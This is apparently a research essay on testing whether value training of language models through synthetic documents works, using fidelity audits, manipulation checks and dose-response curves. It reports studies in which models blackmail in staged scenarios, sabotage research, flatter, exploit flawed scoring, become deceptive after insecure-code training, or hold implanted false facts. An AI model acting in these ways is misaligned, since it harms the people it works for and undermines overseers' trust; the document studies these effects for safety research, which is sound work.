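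Slocum and colleagues ran the most systematic tests of which document features matter, although they were teaching false facts rather than values. They trained Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on documents that asserted, for example, that cakes should bake at 450°F. One experiment started with poor documents containing inconsistencies, vague statements and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and revised a different feature each time. Making the documents consistent with the intended facts and stating those facts more directly each helped a lot. Making the documents realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or missing altogether.

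The researchers also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the corpus, while keeping it at 40,000 documents. With more prompts, the model was no better at answering direct questions about the false fact, but it used the fact much more when reasoning about related matters. Value training depends on applying what was learned in this way, because a specification cannot anticipate every situation. A team with a repetitive corpus might see its model recite the rule well but fail the held-out evaluation, and wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't generalise.

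Google DeepMind researchers disagree with Slocum and colleagues about realism in training documents. After early failures, the DeepMind researchers made their realism checks stricter, and they list this among the changes that seemed to help, though they did not test it separately. The difference between facts and traits may explain the disagreement. An unrealistic document can still state an oven temperature correctly, but a document that forces an admission of error into a conversation that doesn't call for one shows a different trait from the one intended.

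### Patterns across the corpus

Some faults can't be seen in any single document. A grader reading one example at a time would have passed the data that taught Google DeepMind's model to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?". According to the researchers, if nearly every example has the form "in situation X, do Y", the model can do just as well by learning "always do Y". The remedy is to include situations in which Y would be wrong. In the invented audit, only the 90 documents in the last row do this.

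The researchers built a three-step check for such patterns, which they run before training, when faults are still easy to fix. First, a language model scans batches of examples and lists whatever recurs within each batch. The researchers then merge the lists and keep only patterns that appeared in more than one scan. Finally, they build an automated grader for each remaining pattern and use it to count how often the pattern occurs in a larger sample.

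The researchers ran one of their scans after a model got worse at a test in which it plays a therapist and must not endorse a client's delusions. They found that many training examples opened by validating the user's feelings, which seemed a likely cause. But when they removed those examples and retrained, the model endorsed delusions about as often as before, even though its own use of such openings fell from 26% to 20%. Removing a second pattern, in which the first sentence immediately agrees or disagrees with the user, cut that habit from 52% to 41% and also left the delusion score much the same. The model had plainly picked up both habits, but the test score barely depended on them. Finding an over-represented pattern is therefore not enough to explain a negative result, and researchers also have to remove the pattern and see whether the result changes.

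The scan also found a recurring plot in the midtraining documents, in which a character criticises Gemini for some action and then suddenly realises that the action was right. The researchers suspect that this made the lesson less clear, since half of each story presented the intended behaviour as a fault. Slocum and colleagues found a similar quirk in their own corpus, where words expressing surprise were much more common than in ordinary web text. Asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often led it to reveal the planted fact.

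Negation can also mislead an audit. Mayne and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can fail to learn the negations in their training data, a problem called negation neglect. Suppose a document describes in detail how an assistant might bury an error in a footnote, then adds that a good assistant never does this. A human reader, and probably an automated grader, would say that the document expresses the rule, but a model that misses the negation would be taught to bury errors. The audit should therefore record whether a document shows the intended behaviour or only rejects the opposite, and a cautious team would rely mainly on the first kind. Anthropic takes a similar precaution in its instructions for writing documents about its constitution. The documents may criticise the constitution, but any words they attribute to Claude must be fully in line with it, in case the model learns misbehaviour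 from the examples.

### Which features must the corpus preserve?

Every corpus departs from its specification somewhere, because turning a few pages into 20,000 documents requires inventing people, settings and conversations. The team therefore has to decide which departures count as unfaithful. Programme evaluators have long disagreed about this.

Fixsen (2025), in *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation*, argues that developers should identify a programme's essential components during the original research, and that users should deliver those components instead of adapting them to local habits. He approves of setting a standard, such as 80% fidelity, that a programme must meet before the trial starts. Researchers in Bangladesh did something like this in a trial of sanitation and child nutrition. Three months in, they found fidelity of only 30% to 60%, so they gave the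 health workers more support and waited until it reached 86% to 93% before running the experiment. A value-training team can do the same for less money by fixing its documents before paying for a training run.

Fixsen's evidence that fidelity matters includes a study of 25 family therapists who treated 427 families of young offenders. Of the young people whose therapists were in the top fifth for fidelity, 8% reoffended, compared with 34% for the bottom fifth. The therapists who followed the method most closely may also have been better therapists in other ways, so fidelity may not explain the whole gap.

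He would accept a fidelity measure only if its correlation with outcomes is at least 0.70 in absolute value. That requirement is sensible for a programme that works, but not for interpreting negative results. If a specification is useless, expressing it more faithfully won't improve outcomes, so even a perfect measure of fidelity won't correlate with them. A low correlation could therefore mean either a bad measure or a bad specification, which are the two explanations the team is trying to tell apart. The team can avoid this problem by comparing the measure with the judgement of careful human readers.

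Rhoads and colleagues think strict adherence is often the wrong standard. Their example is an evaluation of Japanese lesson study, in which teachers jointly plan a lesson, watch one of them teach it, and discuss what the pupils learned. Teachers are supposed to decide how often to meet and how to run most of the process. The evaluators knew only a standard list of fidelity components, so they recorded details such as the number and length of meetings, which had little to do with why lesson study might work. A former teacher from Japan on the project's advisory board could describe what a good group does, but by then the funding arrangements had fixed the measures. Rhoads and colleagues conclude that evaluators should first ask "fidelity to what?" and should allow for positive infidelity, meaning a departure from the plan that serves the programme's purpose.

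The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fixsen allows users to vary anything that isn't essential, and Rhoads and colleagues accept strict adherence for established programmes with detailed instructions. They differ most over new programmes, where nobody yet knows what is essential, and the same is true of a new specification. A randomised trial that Hill describes suggests following a programme closely before adapting it. Teachers who followed a reading programme closely for a year and then adapted it got better results than both teachers who kept following it closely and teachers who adapted it from the start.

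The evidence so far suggests that a value-training corpus should keep the reasons behind each rule and the rule's scope, meaning when it applies and what should happen when it conflicts with another. The results of Kutasov and colleagues support keeping the reasons, as does the experiment in which Li and colleagues added reasons to a set of rules. On scope, the document that worked best for Google DeepMind explained how to trade traits off against each other and when not to follow them. A list of 205 separate statements can easily leave out this guidance, so an audit needs extra entries for priorities and exceptions. Genre, tone and the standing of imaginary experts can probably vary freely.

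This short list comes from a handful of experiments and may not hold for every specification. Carroll and colleagues advise implementing the whole intervention faithfully when its essential components are unknown. They also recommend identifying those components by comparing versions that contain different ones, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they removed steps from their process.

Positive infidelity, a departure from the plan that improves results, is welcome in a school but needs more caution in a test of a specification. Suppose the model writing documents about admitting mistakes keeps adding scenes in which the assistant rechecks its calculations. The trained model might then leave fewer hidden errors, and the team would credit the rule about admitting mistakes, which doesn't mention checking. If the team later removed those scenes and the improvement vanished, it would probably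 suspect the new training run. An audit should therefore record what the documents add to the specification as well as what they leave out.

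## Did the model learn what the data taught?

A model may not learn a rule even if the team has read every document in its corpus and found the rule faithfully expressed. Experimental psychologists have a similar problem when they try to produce a state of mind, because the attempt may not work. To test whether anxiety makes people seek company, the psychologist Stanley Schachter had an experimenter tell participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. He couldn't be sure that this would frighten them, so they rated their anxiety before saying whether they would rather wait alone or with others. The rating was a manipulation check, which measures whether an intervention changed what it was supposed to change, separately from the final outcome.

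In value training, the final outcome might be the number of errors the model hides, and the check would test whether the model learned the rule about admitting them. If the model passes the check but hides no fewer errors, that result counts against the rule only if the check was hard to pass.

### What psychologists dispute about these checks

Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, cite a survey in which more than three quarters of social psychologists considered the checks necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. They are more sceptical, mainly because a check can itself affect the participant. People who have just rated their own anger may feel calmer for having expressed it, or angrier for having named it. In one famous experiment, people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication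 found no such effect, but its researchers had also pointed a video camera at participants to check that they followed the instructions. A later team ran the experiment with and without a camera and found the effect only without it. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, so whether the camera mattered is still disputed.

Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, defend manipulation checks. They argue that without a check, a failed replication may show only that the manipulation was ineffective. They agree that a clumsy check can spoil an experiment, but they think researchers should respond by designing better checks. They also want more demanding checks. An attention check shows only that participants read the instructions, while what they call a diagnostic check shows that the intended state changed and that rival states did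 not. Of 175 studies published in a leading journal in 2018, about 40% included some kind of check and only 5% attempted a diagnostic one.

Experimental manipulations and the checks on them often lack evidence of validity. In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, Chester and Lasko (2021) examined 348 manipulations from 2017. Researchers had created most of them for the study at hand, most of the checks were a single question, and about two fifths of the manipulations had no evidence of validity beyond appearing valid. Chester stressed in VCU News' *An untested foundation?* that this leaves their validity unknown but doesn't show that they are invalid.

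Both sides approve of testing a manipulation in a pilot study before the main experiment. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* that checks cannot rule out alternative explanations, but they make an exception for pilots.

Much of the difficulty that worries Hauser and colleagues doesn't arise with a language model. Questioning a saved model doesn't change its weights, so the team can question one copy and give the 200 tasks to another. The questions can still affect how the model does the tasks if both are in the same conversation. A different form of the problem arises if the team keeps adjusting the training until the check scores look good, because the model may then have learned to pass the check and little else.

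Another of their objections applies fully to models. In some of Schachter's later experiments, the threat of shocks did not reliably raise anxiety, so he regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were. The relationship between anxiety and wanting company had not been significant when he compared the assigned groups, but it became significant after the regrouping. People who become anxious easily may differ from calm people in many other ways, though, and any of those differences might explain why they prefer company. Hauser and colleagues point out that random assignment does not rule out these explanations, because nobody assigned the participants their answers to the check.

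### Keep the runs that fail

A team that trains several models may similarly want to discard the ones that fail a check, because a model that never learned the rule doesn't seem to be a test of it.

Suppose the team trains ten models on the rule and ten comparison models, each with a different seed. By chance, half the models in each group are more capable and leave 50 errors hidden, while the others leave 70. The rule has no effect, so both groups average 60. But the more capable models are also better at reciting what they have read. If the team discards the five trained models that fail a recall check, the remaining five average 50, and the team reports an improvement that the rule did not cause. The bias can also hide a real benefit, for example if the models that recite best are the ones training damaged in other ways.

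Applying the check to both groups doesn't solve the problem. A comparison model that lists honesty about mistakes among its values must have learned to do so from something other than the new documents. So the models that pass in one group may differ in kind from those that pass in the other, even if equal numbers pass.

To compare the groups safely, the team should keep every run in its assigned group and report the check results alongside. This comparison measures the effect of trying to teach the rule this way, including when the teaching fails. If a run failed because somebody loaded the wrong file, the team should repeat it with the same seed. Otherwise, it should exclude runs only for reasons settled before the value training began, such as a corrupted starting model. The team can use the checks much more freely in a pilot, where it can change the intervention as often as it likes before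 the main experiment.

### A ladder of checks

"Learning a value" could mean several things, and no single check covers them all. The table lists five checks, roughly in order of how demanding they are, using the rule about admitting mistakes as the example.

| Check | Question for the trained model | A failure suggests | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen documents | Does it predict new documents about the rule better than the comparison model does? | The training hardly took hold, perhaps because of a wrong file or setting | Whether it learned more than the documents' style |
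| Recall | Does it mention admitting mistakes when asked about its values? | The documents never stated the rule clearly, or the model doesn't connect the rule with itself | Whether it uses what it can recite |
| Application | Does it use the rule in situations unlike those in the documents? | It memorised statements or learned the rule too narrowly | Whether it would drop the rule under pressure |
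| Resistance to challenge | Does it keep to the rule when someone argues against it? | Its hold on the rule is shallow | Whether it acts on the rule when nobody raises the subject |
| Internal representation | Do its internal activations resemble those for values it already had? | The training stored the rule differently, which may or may not matter | Whether those activations affect what it does |

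The order is only a convenience, because a model can fail a low rung and pass a higher one.

### Loss, and a check made at the training step

For the first check, the team holds back some documents and measures the model's average loss per token on them, the quantity that pretraining minimizes. This takes little compute and catches gross errors, but the loss will also fall if the model has learned only that such documents tend to be emails with a contrite tone. For a sharper check, the team writes each test document twice, once with the assistant disclosing its error and once with the assistant hiding it, and looks at whether training widened the gap in loss between the two versions.

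*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) shows that loss is easy to misread. Speck and Shepard trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch. For 24 of them, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single early training step with a row containing a 194-token passage. Eight models saw fluent prose about a real person, eight saw the same kind of prose about an invented person, and eight saw random characters.

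The two fluent passages produced different losses in all eight seeds at the training step where they were introduced, with a p-value of about two in a million. That loss was computed with the weights from before the model updated on the passage, so the difference shows only that the two texts differ, not that the manipulation worked. Two passages that differed only in punctuation would also have produced different losses.

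Evidence of learning came fifty steps later. Models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other fluent passage, by about 0.04 nats, or roughly 4% more probability on each correct token. This difference again appeared in all eight seeds. By the end of training, about 9,300 steps later, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it. For the passage about the invented person, they would probably have detected the difference if it had persisted at full size, since they had an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.025 nats. For the other passage, a difference had to be 0.079 nats for them to have the same chance of detecting it, so they could have missed an effect that hadn't shrunk at all.

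The choice of comparison group also mattered, because comparing each group with the eight models that received no passage would have led to the opposite conclusions. At the end of training, the largest difference between any group and those eight models was on a passage that group had never seen. This difference came from a general drift shared by all the models whose data had changed.

Value training repeats the same lesson over millions of tokens, so an experiment in which a tiny model sees one passage once is weak evidence about how quickly values fade. The experiment is more useful as a guide to measurement. A team should measure the loss after the model has trained on the documents and again at the end of training. It should also train a comparison model on similar documents with different content. Otherwise, it can't distinguish the effect of learning the rule from the effect of reading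 more synthetic text.

### Reciting values and acting on them

The early Google DeepMind models are the clearest case of models passing a recall check without a matching change in behaviour. Midtraining raised their recall of the intended traits before it improved their behaviour. To measure recall alone, the researchers asked abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" An automated grader scored each point in an answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched one of the intended traits, and the researchers averaged the scores.

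Demonstration fine-tuning had nearly the opposite effect. It raised recall much less than midtraining did but improved results on all four of the team's safety tests. Evidently, a model can act on a trait it doesn't list when asked. Poor recall is therefore a bad reason to dismiss a model trained on demonstrations, though it should worry a team that relied on documents.

Recall also needs a baseline. Most chatbots will say they value honesty even without training on a new rule about mistakes, so only the difference from the comparison model is evidence of learning. An invented specification, such as the crew-assignment charter of Baines and colleagues, largely avoids this problem because a model could hardly have learned it elsewhere.

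Psychologists also face a gap between what people recall and the state an experiment is meant to produce. Some experiments try to make people feel powerless by having them remember a time when they lacked control, then asking how little control they had on that occasion. As *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out, a low rating may show only that participants remembered a suitable event, not that they feel powerless now. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) describes a more troubling case from treatment programmes for sex offenders, some of whom learn to express remorse fluently without changing their behaviour.

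Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. They measured the models' factual recall of the constitution, the quality of their answers to open-ended questions about values, and their rate of blackmail in staged scenarios. Across their experimental models, better recall was closely associated with better open-ended answers and less blackmail. They concluded that the models had not simply memorised the text and had "somewhat" internalised its content.

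The correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that recalling the constitution helps prevent blackmail, because the models had trained on different amounts of text. Training on more documents could improve recall and separately reduce blackmail. Comparing models trained on equal numbers of tokens would be a better test. In one case, reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the open-ended answers, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why.

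When the researchers converted their training documents into conversations with the same content, the resulting models did worse on factual knowledge of the constitution, but the gap on open-ended questions was smaller. They suggest that models have learned to absorb facts from documents, whereas a conversation may teach the model that the assistant tends to make things up on this topic. A team that compared the two formats only on factual recall would overestimate the advantage of documents for shaping behaviour.

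The wording of a question can change the result. After the constitution training, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The gap remained when the researchers added conversations that showed the intended values, and it was also present in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in a staged scenario more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

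Documents about Claude teach facts about a named character, and a model can learn those facts without answering as that character. A team should therefore ask recall questions both about Claude and about the model itself. If a model answers that Claude always admits mistakes but doesn't list this among its own values, it has learned the rule only as a fact about Claude. A negative result from that model is very little evidence against the rule.

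### How deep does the learning go?

The most thorough test of the upper rungs is the work of Slocum and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a model really believes a false fact that researchers have implanted in it. They chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility and, in most experiments, implanted one at a time. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
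- **Mechanistic editing.** An algorithm called AlphaEdit altered the model's weights directly to replace one association, such as a baking temperature of 350°F, with another.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 documents consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

The test of generality used tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and document-trained models both used the false fact in such tasks, but edited models mostly did not.

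Prompting looked as effective as document training until the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to reason from first principles. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while document-trained models mostly kept defending it, and some tried to persuade their opponent that it was true. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken belief in six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model built for extended reasoning, even with up to about 1,200 tokens of critical thought.

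The researchers tested internal representation with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. After both prompting and document training, a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the fact it replaced as false. Prompted models therefore passed this test, although they had failed under challenge. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model. They trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, then tested them on facts left out of the probes' training. The table shows the results for document training.

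| Type of false fact | Example | Use in new tasks and resistance to challenge | Harder probe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Strong | Probes missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Strong | Probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly strong | Probes detected them |
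| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weaker and inconsistent | Probes detected them |

The top row is less impressive than it looks. The untrained model already leaned towards many of these false versions, because the true events were surprising. Models also often declined to answer open-ended questions about events after their training data, and the researchers scored only the answers given. The untrained model declined about half the time and the trained one about a fifth of the time, so their scores are based on different selections of answers, a problem that also arises when a comparison drops failed runs.

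The gravity example shows how a model's belief can depend on the question. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that asserted the law, it identified the law as false. A team that ran only one of those tests would have confidently reached the wrong conclusion. Probe results also need careful interpretation. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe might pick out implanted facts by some quirk of the training documents, so detecting a fact doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves it.

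The experiments did not test values, which the paper lists as a limitation. The application and challenge tests are fairly easy to adapt. A team can ask the model how an assistant should handle an error in a setting the documents never mention, then have another model argue that disclosure would only upset the client. The truth probe is harder to adapt because "if you have made a mistake, say so" is neither true nor false. A model might follow a rule that conflicts with a strong habit in some settings and reject it in others, as happened with the inverse cube law, but experiments on facts alone can't show whether it would.

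### A check closer to the behaviour

All of these checks can miss a difference between what a model says and what it does. Some of the models that Baines and colleagues trained endorsed the charter but ignored it when choosing crews. A model that defends a rule through four turns of argument has shown that it can talk consistently about the rule when the rule is obviously the subject.

The team with the mistake-admitting rule can test something closer to the behaviour without repeating its final test. It could set 100 tasks in which the model is certain to learn of its own error, for instance because a tool reports that the total it just wrote is wrong, and count how often the finished work mentions the error. The 200 original tasks differ because they also require the model to notice errors for itself.

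Suppose the comparison model discloses 40 of the 100 errors and the trained model discloses 95, but both leave 60 errors hidden in the original tasks. The trained model has learned the rule and acts on it, so too little training or a misunderstanding of the rule probably doesn't explain the failure on the original tasks. The most likely problem is the rule itself, which doesn't require the model to look for errors. If the trained model had disclosed only 41, the result would have shown that the training had not changed its behaviour. A test of whether the model could recall the rule might have given the same result in both cases.

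The team should also look for unintended changes, as Fiedler and colleagues recommend. Google DeepMind found that training on data without tool calls sometimes made its models worse at using tools. In a test where misconduct requires a tool, such a model can appear to refuse on principle, and it may even produce a made-up reason for not acting. Similarly, a model that finishes fewer tasks will leave fewer hidden errors in finished work. The researchers guarded against this with separate tests of general chat and coding ability.

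If the trained model discloses 41 errors and its other abilities are intact, the team still doesn't know whether it needs different documents or more of the same kind.

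## Was there enough training to expect an effect?

Pharmacologists face a similar problem when a drug shows no effect. The drug may be inert, or the patients may have taken too little of it, and a trial with a single dose can't show which. In a dose-response study, researchers give several doses and measure how the response changes between them. Value-training teams can borrow most of this method. The FDA's 1994 guideline *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* lists four designs for such studies.

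### Why one dose isn't enough

*Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* describes the Hill equation, also called the sigmoidal Emax model, as the most commonly used curve relating the amount of a drug to its effect. With a baseline added, it is

E(d) = E0 + Emax · d^h / (ED50^h + d^h)

where

- d is the dose,
- E(d) is the expected result at that dose,
- E0 is the result with no treatment,
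- Emax is the largest change the treatment can produce at any dose,
- ED50 is the dose that produces half of that change, and
- h is the steepness of the curve.

When h is 1, even small doses have some effect, and each additional token adds a little less. When h is larger, small doses have almost no effect, and the effect rises sharply around ED50.

Suppose the team with the mistake-admitting rule uses a hard disclosure test, on which the comparison model reports 20% of the errors it knows about. Suppose also that training can add at most 40 percentage points, and that 100 million tokens would add half of that. Then E0 is 20, Emax is 40, ED50 is 100 million and, to begin with, h is 1. Training on 10 million tokens gives 20 + 40 × 10/110, or 23.6%. Training on 100 million gives 40%, and 400 million gives 52%.

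If the test has 100 tasks, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about six points from chance alone. The team would probably miss the gain of 3.6 points at 10 million tokens but would almost certainly detect the gain of 32 points at 400 million. If h is 2, the result at 10 million tokens is only 20.4%, and no practical test could distinguish this treatment from one with no effect.

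The table compares five treatments, all with E0 at 20.

| Treatment | 10M tokens | 100M tokens | 400M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert (Emax 0) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Weak (Emax 4, ED50 1M, h = 1) | 23.6 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| The team's treatment (Emax 40, ED50 100M, h = 1) | 23.6 | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| The same, but steeper (h = 2) | 20.4 | 40.0 | 57.6 |
| Strong but slow (Emax 80, ED50 210M, h = 1) | 23.6 | 45.8 | 72.5 |

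At 10 million tokens, the weak and strong treatments give exactly the same result, so even a perfect measurement at that dose could not tell them apart.

The number of doses a team needs depends on what it wants to know. *Joining the Dots*, a paper on combining drug trials, notes that two doses, one of which can be a placebo, are enough to fit a curve with one unknown. The Hill curve has more unknowns. In *Integrating PBPK Simulation and In Vitro Pharmacodynamics*, a laboratory study of a drug's toxicity, four concentrations were too few to determine Emax, the steepness and the half-maximal concentration together, so the researchers had to assume a value for the last. A team interpreting a negative result can often manage without the full curve, because it mainly needs to know whether the result has stopped changing as the dose increases.

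Adding smaller doses also takes relatively little compute. A team already planning to train a model on 300 million tokens can add models trained on 10, 30 and 100 million tokens with less than 50% more training compute.

In the FDA's simplest design, the parallel one, each group of patients receives a different fixed dose. A value-training team can do this better than a drug company because it can give each dose to an identical copy of the same model. In forced titration, every patient moves up through the doses in turn. The equivalent is to train one model and test checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way. This takes less compute, but developers usually reduce the size of the training steps as a run nears its end. A checkpoint taken at 100 million tokens in a 400-million-token run therefore differs from a model whose training was planned to end at 100 million.

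In optional titration, only patients who have not responded get a higher dose. The patients who respond worst therefore end up on the highest doses, so a good drug can appear to stop working as the dose rises. A team has the same problem if it adds training data only for the values it has failed to teach and then compares all its runs.

Comparisons across different methods have a related weakness. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) looks at 1,449 training methods that AI agents devised to reduce problems such as hallucination and social bias. For seven kinds of problem, the correlation between the amount of data and the score was close to zero (−0.12 to 0.11). According to the paper, this was not a dose experiment, because the methods also differed in their objectives, filtering and settings. The result shows that the agents' better methods did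 not tend to use more data, but more data might still have improved any one of them.

### What counts as a dose of training?

The strength of value training depends on more than the number of tokens. Fifty million tokens could be 100,000 documents used once each or 10,000 documents used ten times each, and they could make up half of a short run or 5% of a long one. The strength also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights, and on how many weights training can change. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

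These quantities depend on each other, so a team cannot change one and keep all the others fixed. For example, the total number of tokens is the number of documents times their average length times the number of passes. The table gives a reasonable choice for each dose.

| Dose | Hold fixed while varying it | What changes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of value data | Kind of document, passes, share of the mixture, learning rate | Total length of the run |
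| Distinct documents | Total tokens | Number of times the model sees each document |
| Passes over the data | The set of documents | Total tokens |
| Share of the mixture | Tokens of value data | Amount of ordinary text |
| Learning rate | Data, their order and the number of steps | Possibly the stability of training |
| Weights that training can change | Data and number of steps | The best learning rate |

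When the number of tokens varies, each smaller corpus should be a random sample of the largest one. Otherwise, the corpora differ in content as well as size. Models that receive no value data should still be trained on other text. Baines and colleagues trained their comparison models on the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

Published experiments often change several training settings at once, usually for good practical reasons. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to misbehave. The smaller models learned to exploit flawed scoring from about 1,000 examples over five passes, but flattery from about 20 examples over ten passes. The largest models had lower learning rates and, for most of the flaws, more passes. These settings produced the models the researchers needed, but we can't use them to tell which flaw is easier to teach.

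The amount of training a model receives can also differ from the amount planned. The settings listed in *Alignment midtraining for animals* include an option to load the best checkpoint, rather than the last, when training ends. If the best checkpoint comes halfway through, the final model has received only half the planned training. A team should record how much training the model it tests has received.

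### Two measured curves

Anthropic has published the most encouraging scaling result. Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail in staged scenarios from 65% to 19% by training on a large, carefully built set of documents about Claude's constitution, weighted towards fictional stories about admirable AIs. They also trained models on document sets of various sizes, followed by the same general chat data, and the blackmail rate was still falling at the largest size, 350 million tokens. A team that had stopped much earlier would have badly underestimated the effect of such documents.

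The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones. The researchers acknowledge that this slightly confounds the comparison, though they don't expect a noticeable effect. They may be right, but in their own results, adding about 30 million tokens of stories to other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and some kinds of document worked better than others. If the larger sets also had a better mixture of documents, part of the apparent effect of size came from the mixture. Token counts are a meaningful measure of the amount of training only within one kind of data. The company's advice dataset, for example, worked as well as a corpus 28 times its size.

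Li and colleagues measured a different curve by keeping midtraining at 41 million tokens and increasing the demonstration fine-tuning that followed it from 1,250 examples to 80,000. At every fine-tuning size, the midtrained models misbehaved less than models with the same fine-tuning and no midtraining. The midtrained models also reached comparable results with about 40 times less fine-tuning data for one model, and 10 or 60 times less for the other, depending on whether the examples included written reasoning. In Hill curve terms, midtraining greatly reduced the ED50 of the fine-tuning.

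The advantage nearly vanished at the top of the range for one model, whose misconduct was already close to zero. Someone who tested that model only at 80,000 examples might have concluded that midtraining was useless. The experiment used a single seed, so small differences between neighbouring points mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold reduction in the examples needed. The amount of midtraining stayed fixed at 41 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether that was a lot or a little.

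### Reading the curves together

A curve of outcomes is much easier to interpret beside a curve of the manipulation check. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, plotted both. The experiment steered a model rather than training it, adding a vector representing gratitude to its internal activations at four strengths while it answered questions as 100 different people. Reported gratitude, the manipulation check, rose with every increase in strength. A closely related feeling of being uplifted also rose strongly, but empathy, a more distant outcome, moved inconsistently. Measuring only empathy would have suggested that the vector hardly worked.

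A value-training team can plot the same pair of curves. The check could be the disclosure test, and the outcome could be the number of hidden errors in the original 200 tasks.

| Manipulation check | Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | The training hardly reached the model, so the result reveals little about the rule |
| Rises | Rises | The training works, and a higher dose may work better if neither curve has levelled off |
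| Rises | Flat | The model learned the rule, but the rule does not help |
| Flat | Rises | The check is poor, or something other than the rule changed the behaviour |
| Rises | Improves, then gets worse | High doses damage the model or teach it something unintended |

Two flat curves can result from too small a dose or too small a model. The smallest model that Baines and colleagues trained was probably too small.

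If all the doses tested are low, it is easy to mistake a threshold effect for no effect. For example, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special quarantine mode. They then fine-tuned it to give dangerous advice, with a label saying that it was in that mode, and tested whether it gave dangerous advice without the label. They repeated this at nine midtraining doses, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, each sampled from the same pool, and kept the other settings fixed. Ten million tokens had little effect, but every dose of 100 million or more clearly reduced the dangerous advice the model gave without the label.

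In the same experiment, the rate of dangerous advice fell to 26% at 300 million tokens, then rose to 38% at 1.8 billion, compared with 49% in a model without the midtraining. The researchers suspect negation neglect, but did not test this explanation. Every document showed an AI misbehaving and also stated that this behaviour belonged only in quarantine. With enough repetition, the misbehaviour may have become more prominent than the restriction.

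The rise may also be partly chance. Each dose had only one midtrained model, and the error bars come from five versions of the later fine-tuning. In the main experiment, a separate model midtrained on 300 million tokens from a different set of documents scored 21% instead of 26%. The 12-point rise is larger than that gap, but one repeat at one dose is little evidence of how much such models vary.

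*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models usually reached their final rate of misalignment relatively early in midtraining. Once both the check and the outcome have levelled off, training on more of the same documents probably won't increase the effect, so a team that wants a larger one should change the documents.

A negative result is most informative about a specification when a check rises across training doses but the outcome stays flat, because weak training is then an unlikely explanation.

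But the outcome may need a larger dose than the check does. Suppose h is 2 for both, the check has an ED50 of 20 million tokens, and the outcome has an ED50 of 500 million. At 100 million tokens, the check has made 96% of its possible gain and the outcome only 4%. The plot would misleadingly look like strong evidence against the rule.

Some models trained to write insecure code learn the coding task first and later become hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tracked this using checkpoints from a run of about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 but showed no significant wider misalignment until it was trained further. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before it appeared.

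That checkpoint was the last without a statistically significant difference, so weaker misalignment may have started earlier. The experiment also concerns an unwanted side effect rather than an intended value. Still, it shows that a broad change in behaviour can begin when the narrow lesson is almost complete. A team should therefore keep training well past the point where its check levels off. If the check levels off at 50 million tokens, an outcome that is still flat at 400 million is much stronger evidence against the rule than a flat outcome at 50 million.

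The learning rate can also act as a dose. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the original. This removed about three quarters of the wider misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. A team that lowers the learning rate to stabilize training could likewise lose a broad effect while its manipulation check hardly changes.

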